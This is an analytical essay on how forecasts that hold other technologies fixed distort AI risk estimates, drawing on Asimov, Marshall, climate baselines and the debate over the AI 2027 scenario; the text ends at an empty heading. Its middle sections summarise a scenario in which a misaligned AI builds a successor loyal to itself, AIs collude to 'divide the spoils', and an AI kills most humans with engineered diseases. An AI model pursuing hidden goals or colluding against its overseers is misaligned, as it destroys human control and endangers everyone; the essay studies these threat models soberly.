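# Holding other technologies fixed when forecasting the risks and benefits of AI

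## What it means to hold other technologies fixed

The fixed-technology assumption is that, while one technology changes, all others will stay roughly as they are today. It is a special case of *ceteris paribus* ("other things equal"), the assumption that only the thing under study changes. Forecasts about artificial intelligence (AI) often include this assumption, with AI improving quickly while medicine, energy, robotics and defensive tools stay close to their present state. This can make a danger or benefit look larger or smaller than it will be.

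In his essay "The Elevator Effect", published in *66 Essays on the Past, Present and Future* (1987), the science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov imagines a forecaster in 1850 who wants to describe New York a century later. A magician gives him a glimpse of a photograph of twentieth-century Manhattan, so he knows that many buildings will have more than ten storeys and at least one will have a hundred. He reasons that climbing more than six or seven storeys is hard work, so people high up will seldom leave, and each tower will need its own food shops, barbers and taverns at intervals on the way up. Steam-driven pulleys will haul supplies up the outside. Tenants of the bottom five storeys will pay premium rents. Everyone else will come down by a spiral slide and spend half a day getting home, resting in lounges every five storeys. The picture is rational in every detail but "ludicrously wrong",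 because the forecaster did not think of the elevator.

He was right about tall buildings, the technology he set out to forecast. His error came entirely from another technology, the passenger elevator, which he nearly predicted, since his steam pulleys already lifted goods. Asimov then made his own forecast of New York in 2020, letting many technologies advance together. He expected home computers to be as common as television sets, which was a good guess. He also expected fusion power stations to be important, and the city to thin out into parks and farmland because communications would make distance irrelevant. But no fusion power station existed in 2020, and that year's census counted a record 8.8 million New Yorkers. Letting other technologies advance improves a forecast only if the forecaster is roughly right about which ones advance and how fast.

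### A sound method and an unsound prediction

Alfred Marshall, in *Principles of Economics* (1890), made *ceteris paribus* a standard tool of economics. He wrote that an economist facing a complex question studies one part at a time and shuts the disturbing causes "in a pound called Caeteris Paribus" (a pound is an enclosure for stray animals). Narrowing the question makes the answer more exact but less like real life. The economist then lets the causes out of the pound a few at a time and combines the partial answers. Many forecasts that hold other technologies fixed skip this second step. The economist Joseph Persky, quoted in the Conversable Economist's *Alfred Marshall and the Origin of Ceteris Paribus* (2016), reads the phrase as a warning that an analysis may be leaving something out, not as a claim that nothing else has changed.

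Marshall's example of the price of fish shows that the same rise in demand can have opposite effects on price, depending on what is held fixed. Suppose a cattle disease makes meat expensive for a year or two and people turn to fish. Over that period the number of trained sailors barely changes, and the weather changes so fast that its effects cancel out. Marshall ignores both and concludes that fish will cost more. Now suppose the new taste lasts a generation. More people take up fishing, boatbuilders and netmakers work on a larger scale and more cheaply, and if the sea holds enough fish, the price ends up lower than before.

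Marshall thought that holding other things fixed does little harm over short periods, but that "violence is required" to hold broad forces fixed for a generation, because small indirect influences can accumulate. He saw the greatest danger in industries whose costs fall as they grow, where he thought people were also most tempted to use the method. What counts as a short period depends on how quickly the things held fixed actually change. For AI, then, the number of years in a forecast matters less than the difference between the pace of AI progress and the pace of the other technology. Five years is short compared with the time it takes to build a nuclear power station, but long for software defences.

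Philosophers have since made the idea more precise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ceteris Paribus Laws* (2011) adopts Gerhard Schurz's distinction between a comparative and an exclusive reading. On the comparative reading, other factors stay the same. For example, more alcohol in a driver's blood raises the chance of an accident if the driver and the road are otherwise unchanged. On the exclusive reading, disturbing factors are absent, as when a planet moves in an ellipse because no force but the sun's pull acts on it. The two readings are easy to confuse, but a forecaster who keeps today's defences in place makes a weaker assumption than one who leaves defences out, and only the second treats the attacker as unopposed.

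On the comparative reading, a claim that X raises Y, other things equal, holds fixed only the factors that X does not influence. If AI speeds up vaccine design, then vaccine design is not one of the "other things". A forecast that holds it fixed anyway can be useful, but it leaves out one of AI's effects and so does not estimate AI's total effect.

Randomised experiments are the cleanest use of the method. The experimenter splits a group of people at random, changes one thing for one half, and compares the two halves. Random assignment makes the halves alike in everything else, apart from random error, so the experimenter doesn't have to list the other factors. Giving one half an AI system lets the experimenter measure uplift, which is how much using the system increases a person's ability to do something. The result is an estimate of the system's effect given the laboratory equipment, search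 engines and safeguards at the time of the trial. Using it to predict what will happen in a later year requires further assumptions about what those other things will be by then. The nineteenth-century economist John Elliot Cairnes made the same distinction when he described economic doctrines as being about "not what will take place, but what would".

### Three forms of the assumption

Forecasters sometimes hold all technology at today's level, and energy researchers do this deliberately. Pielke, Wigley and Green (2008), in *Dangerous assumptions*, used a "frozen technology" baseline in which the world meets all its future energy needs with the technologies of 1990. They used it to measure how much technical progress the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate science, had already built into its reference scenarios, which assume no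 climate policy. They did not expect technology to stay frozen. To stabilise carbon dioxide at about 500 parts per million, the median scenario needed cumulative cuts of 2,011 gigatonnes of carbon relative to the frozen baseline. In that scenario, 77% of the cuts happened without climate policy, which left 23% for policy to achieve. The IPCC's *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007) describes the same kind of baseline and the same use for it. It also reports that, among scenarios with comparable demand for energy services, cumulative emissions from 1990 to 2100 ranged from 1,038 to 2,128 gigatonnes of carbon, depending on which technologies became available.

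The frozen baseline is sound as a standard of comparison, but as a forecast for a century it would overstate emissions, because equipment does improve. Over a few years, assuming no improvement can be more accurate than assuming some. All the IPCC's scenarios had energy use per unit of economic output falling between 2000 and 2010, but Pielke, Wigley and Green pointed out that it had recently risen, as had carbon emissions per unit of energy. For those years, a forecaster who held both ratios at their 2000 levels would have been more accurate than one who assumed they would improve as expected.

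A different form of the assumption lets one actor's tools improve while everyone else's stay the same. In *York Testifies on ABM*, the physicist Herbert York (1969) called this the "Fallacy of the Last Move". He was testifying to a congressional subcommittee against Safeguard, a proposed system of anti-ballistic missiles (ABMs) to protect American missile silos. Supporters said that a purely defensive system could not speed up the arms race. York agreed that this would be true if deploying it were the last move anyone made. But around 1960 the United States heard of a possible Soviet missile defence and began to consider putting several warheads on each missile to get through it. By 1969 the possibility that the Soviets would do the same had become a main argument for an American defence.

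York conceded that nobody in 1960 could have predicted this chain, and that nobody in 1969 could describe the next one in detail. But the outline of the next one was visible, because Soviet planners would have to assume that Safeguard worked, American planners would have to assume that it did not, and both would build more. A forecaster can thus know that a response is coming, and in which direction it will push, without knowing its form. Vitalik Buterin (2025), in *My response to AI 2027*, makes the same complaint about *AI 2027*, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others in which the leading AI's capabilities grow rapidly while everyone else's stay "in roughly the same place".

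The assumption is hardest to spot when a forecaster lets every technology change but forecasts each one separately and adds up the results, because each forecast still holds the others fixed. Climate planners face this problem when they rank measures by the cost of each tonne of emissions avoided. The World Bank's *What you need to know about abatement costs and decarbonisation* (2023) warns that planners can no longer consider each measure individually, because the measures interact, and uses heat pumps as its example. In an invented case, a house emits 4 tonnes a year from heating. Insulation alone would halve that, saving 2 tonnes. A heat pump alone would cut emissions per unit of heat by three quarters, saving 3 tonnes. Those savings add up to 5 tonnes, more than the house emits, but the two measures together would save 3.5 tonnes and leave half a tonne.

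Adding up the separate effects of technologies can also underestimate their combined effect. Electric cars save little carbon if coal plants charge them, and clean power stations don't cut emissions from petrol cars. Adding the savings from each alone therefore misses most of what they would save together.

### Four couplings

All these errors involve a coupling, a link through which progress in one technology changes the progress or effect of another. Most couplings are one of four kinds.

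An input is a technology that another technology needs to run or grow, as electric cars need batteries and AI needs electricity. Leaving an input out can make a forecast too high or too low. Someone who extends a rising curve of car sales and assumes there will be enough batteries will forecast too many cars if battery factories fall behind. Someone who assumes battery prices won't change will forecast too few cars if prices fall.

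A complement makes another technology more useful, as the elevator did for the tall building. Nathan Rosenberg, a Stanford economist who studied the history of invention, argued that an invention's success may depend on complementary inventions. The Boston Fed's *Perpetual Uncertainty* recounts his example of the laser, which could not carry telephone calls until fibre-optic cable was developed. In 1966 the best transatlantic cable could handle only 138 conversations at once. A forecaster who assumed cables would stay as they were in 1966 would have seen little use for the laser in telephone service. Forecasters who leave out a complement underestimate a technology's harms as well as its benefits.

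Substitutes compete to do the same job. Communication satellites looked promising in the early 1970s but declined in the 1980s when fibre-optic cable arrived, an example Rosenberg uses in *Lack of imagination can stifle progress*. Fibre optics was a complement to the laser and a substitute for the satellite, so a forecaster who overlooked it would have rated the laser too low and the satellite too high. The rival can also be an old technology that improves in response to competition. According to the Stanford University News Service, Rosenberg observed that wooden sailing ships improved most after iron steamships appeared, and gas lamps after the electric bulb. In telecommunications, upgrades to the old transmission system often delayed the new one. A forecast that leaves out substitutes overstates how much difference a new technology makes. For a dangerous technology, this means overstating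 the marginal risk, which is the risk it adds to what existing technologies already allow.

A forecast that leaves out countermeasures, such as spam filters for junk email, overstates the harm a technology will do. A forecast that includes the filters but ignores how senders will get around them understates it. *The Fallacy of the Last Move HA!* (The Last Word on Nothing, 2025) recalls an interview in which Sidney Drell, a physicist who worked on arms control, explained when this problem arises. Drell said that landing on the moon was a purely technical problem because the moon could not run away or put out decoys. With missile defence, there are people who will build something to defeat it.

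### A worked example

In an invented example, an attacker must pass three barriers: getting materials, doing laboratory work and escaping detection. The chance of passing each is 0.5, independently of the others, so the attack succeeds with probability 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 12.5%. AI raises each chance to 0.7. If detection improves, the chance of escaping it falls to 0.2, whether or not the attacker has AI. If laboratory automation arrives, it removes the second barrier.

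| What changes | Materials | Laboratory work | Detection | Attack succeeds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 12.5% |
| AI only | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 34% |
| AI and better detection | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 10% |
| AI and laboratory automation | 0.7 | 1 | 0.7 | 49% |
| AI and both | 0.7 | 1 | 0.2 | 14% |

A fixed-technology forecast puts the attack's chance of success at 34%. If detection improves, that is more than three times too high, and the attack is less likely to succeed than it was before AI. If laboratories automate, 34% is too low by 15 percentage points. The size and direction of the error depend on what the forecaster left out. If AI is the only other change, better detection can cancel AI's contribution without being perfect, by lowering the chance of passing the third barrier to about 0.26.

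Forecasting the changes separately and adding them up gives the wrong answer, because the chances of passing each barrier multiply. AI alone raises the original 12.5% by about 22 percentage points, and better detection alone lowers it by 7.5 points, to 5%. Adding both changes to the original figure gives 27%, but the correct answer is 10%. The effect of AI is 22 points with the old detection and about 5 points with the new, so an experimenter cannot measure it once and assume it will stay the same.

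The table also holds the number of attempts fixed. If automation makes attempts cheap enough for someone to make ten independent ones, each with a 10% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 65%.

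## The argument over AI 2027

*AI 2027* (2025), by Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and colleagues, follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, and its Chinese rival, DeepCent. It has two endings, and the argument is mostly about the "race" ending. In late 2027 OpenBrain's staff find signs that their best AI, Agent-4, is misaligned, meaning that it pursues goals its makers did not intend. A committee of company and government officials votes 6–4 to keep using it, because DeepCent is only two months behind. Agent-4 builds a successor that serves Agent-4's goals, and by December 2027 AI is much better than the best humans at every mental task. In 2028 the successor runs new industrial zones, which produce a million robots a month by the end of the year. China does the same with its own misaligned AI. Both countries build large numbers of new weapons, and in 2029 the two AIs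 arrange a peace under which a joint successor, Consensus-1, replaces them both. People believe that Consensus-1 serves everyone, and for a while life is very good, with cures for most diseases and an end to poverty. In mid-2030, because humans are in the way of its expansion, Consensus-1 kills nearly all of them with engineered diseases that spread unnoticed, and drones hunt down the survivors.

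### Buterin's charge

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, published *My response to AI 2027* in July 2025. He doubts that AI will advance as quickly as it does in the scenario, but he accepts the pace for the sake of argument and questions whether the scenario is consistent. In its infographic, medicine has cured cancer and ageing by 2029, and people can upload their minds to computers. Yet a year later, people are hardly better protected against a new disease than they are today. Buterin argues that forecasters who assume AI will transform medicine must apply that assumption to the dangers they predict as well as the benefits.

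The charge is somewhat too broad, because other technologies do advance in *AI 2027*. By 2029 the scenario includes new missile interceptors and flocks of bird-sized drones that hunt insect-sized ones, and new medicines have been arriving weekly since 2028. But it holds fixed humans' ability to use any of these technologies against the AIs that designed them. It therefore makes York's "last move" assumption. Whether that is an error depends on whether humans, or AIs on their side, would control some of the new tools.

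Buterin considers three ways an AI might win, beginning with disease. Engineers are already developing filters, ventilation and ultraviolet lamps to clean indoor air. Others are working on sensors that could detect an infection within hours or pick up genetic sequences that nobody has seen before. He also expects ways of strengthening the immune system that work better than the Covid vaccines did and are easier to make locally. With enough sensors, he argues, no disease could reach most of the world without setting off an alarm. He answers the worry about slow installation by arguing that if the strongest AI can cover prairies with factories by 2030, as the scenario assumes, the second-strongest can put lamps and filters in buildings by then.

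He does not claim that people would be safe. A war fought with engineered diseases would still be "extremely dangerous", and the defences he lists would do little against insect-sized drones. He hopes for deterrence, because an AI that already holds a powerful position has a lot to lose and might not attack if there were a good chance of partial failure. The AI in the story is cautious enough for this to work for a time. AI 2027 has it wait "unusually long" before its betrayal because it wants to be sure of success. But a cautious AI whose lead keeps growing can also wait until the defences no longer matter, in which case deterrence does little more than delay the attack.

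The second case is hacking. Buterin accepts that an attacker who alone had a superhuman bug-finder would find many flaws. But he argues that if such tools are openly available, developers will run them on their own code before release and leave attackers nothing to find. His evidence is a falling trend in bugs per thousand lines of code. He took the trend from an AI-written survey, and it assumes the best security practice, so it is weak evidence about ordinary software. AI 2027 describes 100 million superintelligent copies thinking at 2,400 times human speed. Buterin's better argument is that if those copies cannot write secure code for the systems that keep people alive, superintelligence is weaker than the scenario assumes. He expects bugs to survive where human intentions are hard to specify, and in programs where companies prefer new features to security.

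Persuasion comes last, since defences are no use if an AI convinces people that they don't need any. Buterin wants people to have an AI on their own devices that is loyal to them and warns them of manipulation. He mentions Message Checker, a Taiwanese app that checks web links and rumours on the user's phone. Getting everyone to adopt such a tool would take too long, so he would start with politicians, civil servants and programmers. This answers only part of the scenario, because *AI 2027* says its story would work even if the AI were no more persuasive than a typical corporate lobbyist. Officials in it trust the AI because its advice is good and nothing has gone wrong so far, and a manipulation detector might find little to flag in that.

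Buterin says his defences work only under three preconditions. First, local authorities must run physical security, and the dominant AI must not control all of them. Second, that AI must be unable to hack every country's defences at once. Third, it must not control the flow of information so completely that nobody wants to prepare. He thinks the first could go either way, depending on whether governments all buy from one supplier. He defends the other two with his arguments about hacking and persuasion. Needing all three is demanding. If each independently had a 70% chance of holding, all three would hold only about a third of the time. They are probably linked, since an AI that could hack every country could also do a lot to control what people read, and this makes them more likely to hold or fail together.

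### The arithmetic of the disease case

Buterin estimates that better air would cut transmission by a factor of 4, prompt quarantine by a factor of 3, and even a crude boost to immunity in the airways by a factor of 1.5. Multiplied together, these give an 18-fold cut. He puts the total at "perhaps 10-20x" and concludes that no existing airborne disease could spread, "even measles".

A disease spreads when its reproduction number, the average number of people each infected person infects, is above 1. Textbooks usually give a range of 12 to 18 for measles in a population without immunity, although estimates from particular outbreaks vary more widely. Dividing the reproduction number by the size of the cut in transmission gives the reproduction number that remains. The last three rows of the table are invented variations on Buterin's figures.

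| Defences | Cut in transmission | Measles, starting at 12 | Measles, starting at 18 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Low end of Buterin's range | 10-fold | 1.2 | 1.8 |
| His three layers multiplied | 18-fold | 0.7 | 1.0 |
| High end of his range | 20-fold | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Clean air covers 80% of transmission | 11-fold | 1.1 | 1.6 |
| Quarantine works half as well | 9-fold | 1.3 | 2.0 |
| Sensors miss the disease, so no quarantine | 6-fold | 2.0 | 3.0 |

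If the defences cut transmission 18-fold, his conclusion about measles holds, but only barely at the top of the textbook range, where each case would lead to one more and the outbreak would stay the same size. At the low end of his own range, the conclusion is wrong because measles would still spread, though much more slowly than without the defences.

Multiplying the three figures assumes that each layer stops the same share of infections regardless of the others. But the layers may overlap. Clean air in offices and trains might stop most infections between strangers but not those between people who live together, which quarantine at home does little to prevent. Quarantine would then cut the remaining infections by less than a factor of three. Layers can also make each other more effective, because testing is easier to keep up when there are fewer cases.

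Coverage matters as much as overlap, because if a fifth of transmission happens in places without clean air, the fourfold cut becomes 2.5-fold. The quarantine figure is the least certain of the three, since it depends on sensors detecting a disease designed to go unnoticed. All these numbers are guesses, as are Buterin's, and he thinks much larger cuts are possible. An engineered disease could also have a higher or lower reproduction number than measles. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives some reason for pessimism, citing a study which suggests that attackers currently have the advantage in biosecurity and that AI may increase it.

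So the disease case shows that a forecaster who holds public health at today's level would overstate how easily an outbreak spreads, but not that the defences would stop one.

### The replies

Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, answered the essay passage by passage on the internet forum LessWrong. He sees no contradiction between the cures and the catastrophe. In his picture of 2028, the leading AI companies buy, merge with or crush their competitors. AIs then invent the wonderful technologies of 2028 and 2029, but nearly all of those AIs belong to OpenBrain or DeepCent and work towards misaligned goals. The other ending of *AI 2027* explicitly includes such a merger. The American president shuts down the projects of the five trailing companies and sells most of their computing power to OpenBrain, whose share of the world's AI computing rises from 20% to 50%.

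Everyone can have a loyal AI on their phone only if somebody knows how to make an AI loyal. Kokotajlo points out that nobody knows how in the race ending. OpenBrain wrongly believes it has solved the problem. DeepCent has raced just as hard and also has a misaligned AI, and American leaders wouldn't trust a Chinese analyst program anyway. Academics or small companies might discover a method in 2028, but that would be too late to matter.

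He grants that a trustworthy AI with a technology company behind it could block any particular attack, including one with disease, but he doubts that such a rival would be close enough behind the leading AI. He thinks six months is probably too far, because the leading AI could find a strategy the follower had not thought of, or sabotage the follower's preparations. He would be more hopeful if several American companies stayed within three months of the leader, but he expects the extra work of making an AI trustworthy would alone delay a company by more than that.

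Kokotajlo also separates surviving an attack from winning a war. He agrees that Buterin's preconditions could be enough to prevent a sudden, total defeat. But to win, a country such as France would need more than an unhackable power grid. It would have to beat an army of robots that the United States and China had built with the world's two largest economies. He concedes that real events would be messier than his story, that longer timelines leave more room for defences, and that people should not treat one dominant AI as the only way forward. He invites Buterin to write a rival scenario running to about 2035, and predicts that it will run into trouble when someone has to build the loyal analysts.

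Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk who has long argued that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone, joined the discussion before reading Buterin's essay. He objected to the general hope that defensive AI will stay ahead of destructive AI. If so, he asked, where is the AI that can talk people out of psychosis induced by other AIs, and why did nobody build it beforehand? He added that even Covid did not lead governments to shut down laboratory research that makes viruses more dangerous, let alone invest heavily in defences.

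Two examples are weak evidence for a general rule, and in both, nobody had a strong commercial or military reason to prevent the harm. Governments do prepare early when they have a budget and a known opponent, as the United States did in York's missile case. Yudkowsky's point is stronger against AI 2027's race ending, because in that scenario the people who control the budgets trust the AI and see no opponent.

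Abram Demski, an AI alignment researcher, objected that a superintelligent AI would probably find a better method than any that people can think of, so showing that disease, hacking and persuasion could each be countered proves little. Taken alone, this argument would count against any defence, and it can't show how much a given defence helps. He objected more specifically that AIs would build all the defensive technology Buterin relies on, and in the scenario the best AIs are allied with each other. AIs that wanted a defence to fail could refuse to build it or build it badly. Demski concludes that Buterin needs a world with many more independent centres of power. Even hundreds of AI companies might not provide one, because they would all train their systems with similar methods on similar data.

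### What a six-month lag means

Tom Davidson, a researcher who studies how quickly AI could transform the economy, disagreed with Kokotajlo about the lag. Davidson thought a delay of six months "seems fine", because rolling out physical infrastructure takes years both for an AI seeking power and for the people defending themselves. He therefore concluded that a world in which only one company solves the alignment problem is safer than Kokotajlo supposes, and that merging all American projects into one is a mistake because it removes the rival who might build the defences.

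Figures from *AI 2027* suggest why Kokotajlo and Davidson disagree. In September 2027 of the scenario, OpenBrain makes a year's worth of progress in AI methods every week. At that pace, a rival six months behind is 26 years behind in research, measured at the old speed, though *AI 2027* predicts that each burst of progress will run into limits. Factories grow much more slowly. *AI 2027* gives the robot economy a doubling time of about a year, or somewhat less while it can trade with humans. With a one-year doubling time, a rival six months behind would have about 70% as many robots as the leader. Kokotajlo is right to worry if one idea can decide the contest, as a new way of hacking might, but Davidson has the better argument if the contest depends on who has installed more equipment.

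A follower helps only if it sides with humans. Lukas Finnveden, who also works on risks from AI, replied to Davidson that several misaligned superintelligences, with no aligned one among them, would probably work together to overthrow humanity and "divide the spoils". The American and Chinese AIs do this in the scenario. Davidson asked why they would make deals only with each other, since one AI could inform on the rest for a reward. He argued that humans can back their promises with laws and courts, while AIs plotting a coup have only each other's word. Finnveden favoured offering such deals but did not expect them to be reliable. Even if humans could prevent a takeover by credibly offering AIs a large share of all future resources, he put the chance that they would do so below 50%. He also thought that humans would eventually be unable to judge which AI was telling the truth about the others.

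Counting companies therefore overstates how many independent defenders there are. Ten AIs that share a flaw in their training may provide no more protection than one. The AI Futures Project, which produced *AI 2027*, considers several competing AIs in a later scenario, *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, which opens with a four-way race. According to its introduction, the outcome depends more on how fast AI improves once it begins to speed up its own development than on the year this starts. That is hard to reconcile with Kokotajlo's concession that longer timelines leave more room for defences, unless nobody uses the extra years.

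### Resilience and slow adoption

Buterin accepted fast progress for the sake of argument, but the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor do not. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, they argue that AI will change the world as electricity did, through slow adoption. In his slides on the essay, Narayanan says the effects will come "over decades". He and Kapoor expect this even if AI methods improve quickly, because people adopt new tools cautiously where mistakes can do serious harm. One of their examples is a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool did well in the developer's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals.

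Their main policy is resilience, which means acting now to improve society's ability to cope with surprises. They would judge AI by the offence-defence balance in each field instead of by what an attacker could do with it, and they think investment in defence can shift that balance. Phishing, the use of fake emails to steal passwords, is one example. An AI that refuses to write such emails would also refuse many legitimate ones. Email filters, browser warnings and staff training work better, and they work whether a person or an AI wrote the message. According to Austin ML Journal Club's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), a summary of the essay, some of the recommended measures would help however AI develops, while others assume that AI remains under human control.

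They oppose nonproliferation, the policy of keeping powerful AI in few hands. They were still making this case in 2026, when their essay *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* called nonproliferation brittle because it depends on a single chokepoint, while resilience spreads defences across society. They also admit that governments have so far been reluctant to pay for resilience. Yudkowsky makes a similar complaint, but they draw the opposite lesson, that governments should start paying before an emergency forces them into harsher measures.

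The AI Futures Project replied in 2025 that the boldest users determine how fast a technology spreads, and that hospitals buying sepsis software are among the most cautious. Doctors had begun to consult ChatGPT without waiting for their hospitals. In one study the group cited, 76% used it for clinical decisions. The group also thinks the only adopters that matter much are the AI companies, the government and the armed forces. Narayanan and Kapoor had explicitly left military AI out of their analysis.

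This is good evidence that software can spread quickly when it needs no new equipment and no one's permission. It is much weaker evidence about air filters or factory robots, and the group acknowledges that AI faces more barriers in industry. Each side may be right about different users, with attackers adopting AI boldly while hospitals and water companies remain cautious. Slow adoption would then hold back defences more than attacks, and a forecast that kept defences at today's level would be more accurate than one that assumed they would keep up with attacks.

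The AI Futures Project's other reply is that filters and passwords stop ordinary criminals but not a determined intelligence agency, and that a hostile superintelligence would be more like the agency. If the attacker's AI and the defender's AI are both misaligned, "then there is no defense". In a footnote, the group allows that defence might be possible if only some AIs were misaligned. It also accepts that the offence-defence balance is a useful measure for some other risks, so the two sides are closer on criminals and terrorists than their general positions suggest.

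### When attackers and defenders both improve

Suppose that the defenders do have AI they can trust. It might seem that equal improvements on both sides would cancel out. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, show why they often don't. They model software with *N* undiscovered flaws. The attacker finds *A* of them and the defender finds *D*, each at random, and the defender repairs whatever it finds. Any flaw that the attacker discovers has a *D*/*N* chance of having been repaired, so the expected number of usable flaws is

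*A* × (*N* − *D*) / *N*,

where neither *A* nor *D* can exceed *N*. If both sides find the same number, the result rises at first, because two small random samples seldom overlap. It peaks when each side finds half the flaws and then falls to zero, because a defender who has found everything leaves nothing to exploit. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this pattern offensive-then-defensive scaling.

The formula can also show how assuming fixed technology changes a forecast. In the table below, the software has 10 flaws, and each unit of effort finds one flaw until none are left. The attacker's effort doubles repeatedly, while the defender's either stays at 2 units, keeps pace, or remains one doubling behind.

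| Attacker's effort | Defender stays at 2 | Defender keeps pace | Defender one doubling behind |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.8 |
| 4 | 3.2 | 2.4 | 3.2 |
| 8 | 6.4 | 1.6 | 4.8 |
| 16 | 8 | 0 | 2 |
| 32 | 8 | 0 | 0 |

If the defender keeps pace with the attacker, holding the defender at 2 units overstates the danger, and by the end it predicts 8 usable flaws where there are none. Even when the defender keeps pace, the danger does not fall straight away, since there are more usable flaws with both sides at 4 units than at the start. A defender one doubling behind also reaches safety, but later and after a worse middle period. This partly supports both Kokotajlo and Davidson, because the lag eventually disappears, provided the attacker does nothing irreversible in the meantime.

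The result depends on conditions that may not hold in practice. In the model, no new flaws appear, but companies release new code every day, so defenders would have to find flaws faster than programmers add them. But if both sides use similar AI tools and so find the same flaws, the defender does better than the formula predicts. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025), a paper about organisations that are slow to update their security, warns that the result assumes companies "will *actually* invest" in defence. For a company that does not invest, the "stays at 2" column is the right forecast.

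Some kinds of conflict never reach the defensive stage. When a ship fires interceptors at incoming missiles, each interceptor can miss. With one interceptor for each missile and an 80% chance of a hit, an average of 2 missiles out of 10 get through, or 20 out of 100. Garfinkel and Dafoe expect this to favour the attacker however large both arsenals become, but they are unsure about swarms of drones. Their paper gives some theoretical support to Buterin's claim that cybersecurity ends up favouring the defender, but it leaves attacks with disease to future research.

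*Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* (2025) models attackers who must get through several defences before anyone detects them. A small change in how fast defenders detect an attack, relative to how fast attackers break through, has the same effect as an exponential change in the number of attacks. Defenders can make up for lost speed by adding defences in proportion. They can also slow attackers down, for instance by locking accounts or requiring a person to approve risky actions.

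### Three questions of fact

Narayanan and Kapoor describe their disagreement with people who expect superintelligence as a clash of worldviews. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they write that contradictory worldviews can each seem obviously true to the people who hold them. But much of the dispute over *AI 2027* is about three questions concerning how the world works.

The best defence of the fixed-technology assumption is a large speed gap, meaning that AI progresses much faster than other technologies. In *AI 2027*, an AI that outperforms the best human programmers arrives in March 2027 and superintelligence arrives in December. Nobody could refit the world's buildings in those nine months, so holding buildings fixed barely affects the forecast's accuracy. This argument doesn't apply to software, which AIs can rewrite at their own speed, or to the two and a half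 years between December 2027 and the attack, when the scenario's own economy is producing robots by the million. *AI 2027* says that AI's advance during 2027, from roughly matching a research engineer to surpassing humans at everything, might go five times faster or slower, taking anywhere from about ten weeks to five years. In ten weeks almost everything physical would stay the same, but in five years a government could carry out a large building programme. A note added in November 2025 says that 2027 had been the authors' single most likely year for AI of this kind, and that their median estimates were somewhat later. A later date gives people more time to install defences before the gap opens, though it doesn't narrow the gap.

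The sides also differ on who would control the defensive tools. Buterin expects the best and second-best AIs to work for different parties. Kokotajlo expects mergers and shared flaws in training to leave no independent AI worth trusting. If Kokotajlo is right, inventing better defences changes little, because the attacker would control them. A forecast that omits those defences would then be wrong about the technology but right about the outcome. Merger laws, governments' choice of suppliers and progress in making AI trustworthy will all affect who controls the tools, so forecasting inventions alone cannot settle the disagreement.

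Davidson and Kokotajlo disagree about the deployment lag, the time between a technology working and being widely used, and Narayanan and Kapoor base most of their case on it. A long lag delays both an AI that needs factories and robots before it can act and everyone who wants filters and sensors, though not necessarily equally. In the race ending, the attacker releases its diseases in some major cities, while the defenders would have to equip most of the world's buildings. New medicines also move through the American drug regulator at "unprecedented (but still excruciatingly slow) speed" two years before the attack in the story.

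## How published threat models treat other technologies

AI companies also have to choose what to hold fixed when they decide whether to release a system, and they publish much of their reasoning. That reasoning is based on a threat model, a step-by-step account of how a harm could come about, who would cause it and what obstacles they would face. The obstacles are usually something other than AI, such as a scarce skill, an expensive machine or a well-defended network. Anyone who writes a threat model therefore assumes something about how long these obstacles will last, even if they don't discuss it.

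### Measuring what AI adds

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues set out the usual method in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024). The paper covers open models, which anyone can download and the developer can't take back. Critics had pointed to dangerous information that such models would give out, often without checking whether a search engine would supply it too. The group proposed that analysts instead estimate the marginal risk, meaning the risk that open models add, in six steps. The analyst identifies the threat and who poses it, estimates the risk that exists without open models, and lists the defences already in place. The analyst then gathers evidence of how much risk the model adds despite those defences, assesses how easily people could defend themselves against the added risk, and states the uncertainties and assumptions. The group concluded that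 the research available at the time was not good enough to show how much risk open models added.

The fifth step lets defences respond. An analyst who stops after the fourth has calculated

marginal risk = risk with the model − risk without the model

for a world in which nobody reacts. As in the earlier example of the three barriers, the answer also depends on the other technologies that the attacker and the defender have.

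Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone planning a biological attack must obtain materials, know what to do and carry out the laboratory work. The chances of doing each are 0.2, 0.25 and 0.2, so the attack has a 1% chance of success. An AI model raises the second chance to 0.75 and the third to 0.3, which raises the chance of success to 4.5%. Suppose other technologies then change too. Cheaper DNA synthesis (the making of DNA to order) doubles the chance of obtaining materials, while wider screening of customers and their orders cuts it to a quarter. Automated laboratories raise the chance of completing the laboratory work to 0.8.

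| The world in which both risks are measured | Without the AI | With the AI | Added by the AI | Risk multiplied by |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Today | 1% | 4.5% | 3.5 points | 4.5 |
| DNA synthesis is cheaper | 2% | 9% | 7 points | 4.5 |
| More suppliers screen orders | 0.25% | 1.1% | 0.9 points | 4.5 |
| Anyone can hire an automated laboratory | 4% | 12% | 8 points | 3 |
| Only people with the AI can run the laboratory | 1% | 12% | 11 points | 12 |
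| A rival's equally capable model is already public | 4.5% | 4.5% | 0 points | 1 |

The same AI model adds 7 percentage points of risk in one world and 0.9 in another, although it multiplies the risk by 4.5 in both. A trial that reports only the multiple would miss this difference. Automated laboratories that anyone can hire lower the multiple but increase the risk the AI adds. They make its help with laboratory work redundant, so the multiple falls from 4.5 to 3. But the added risk more than doubles, because the AI's knowledge is more useful when more of the people who know what to do can do it.

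### Frozen baselines

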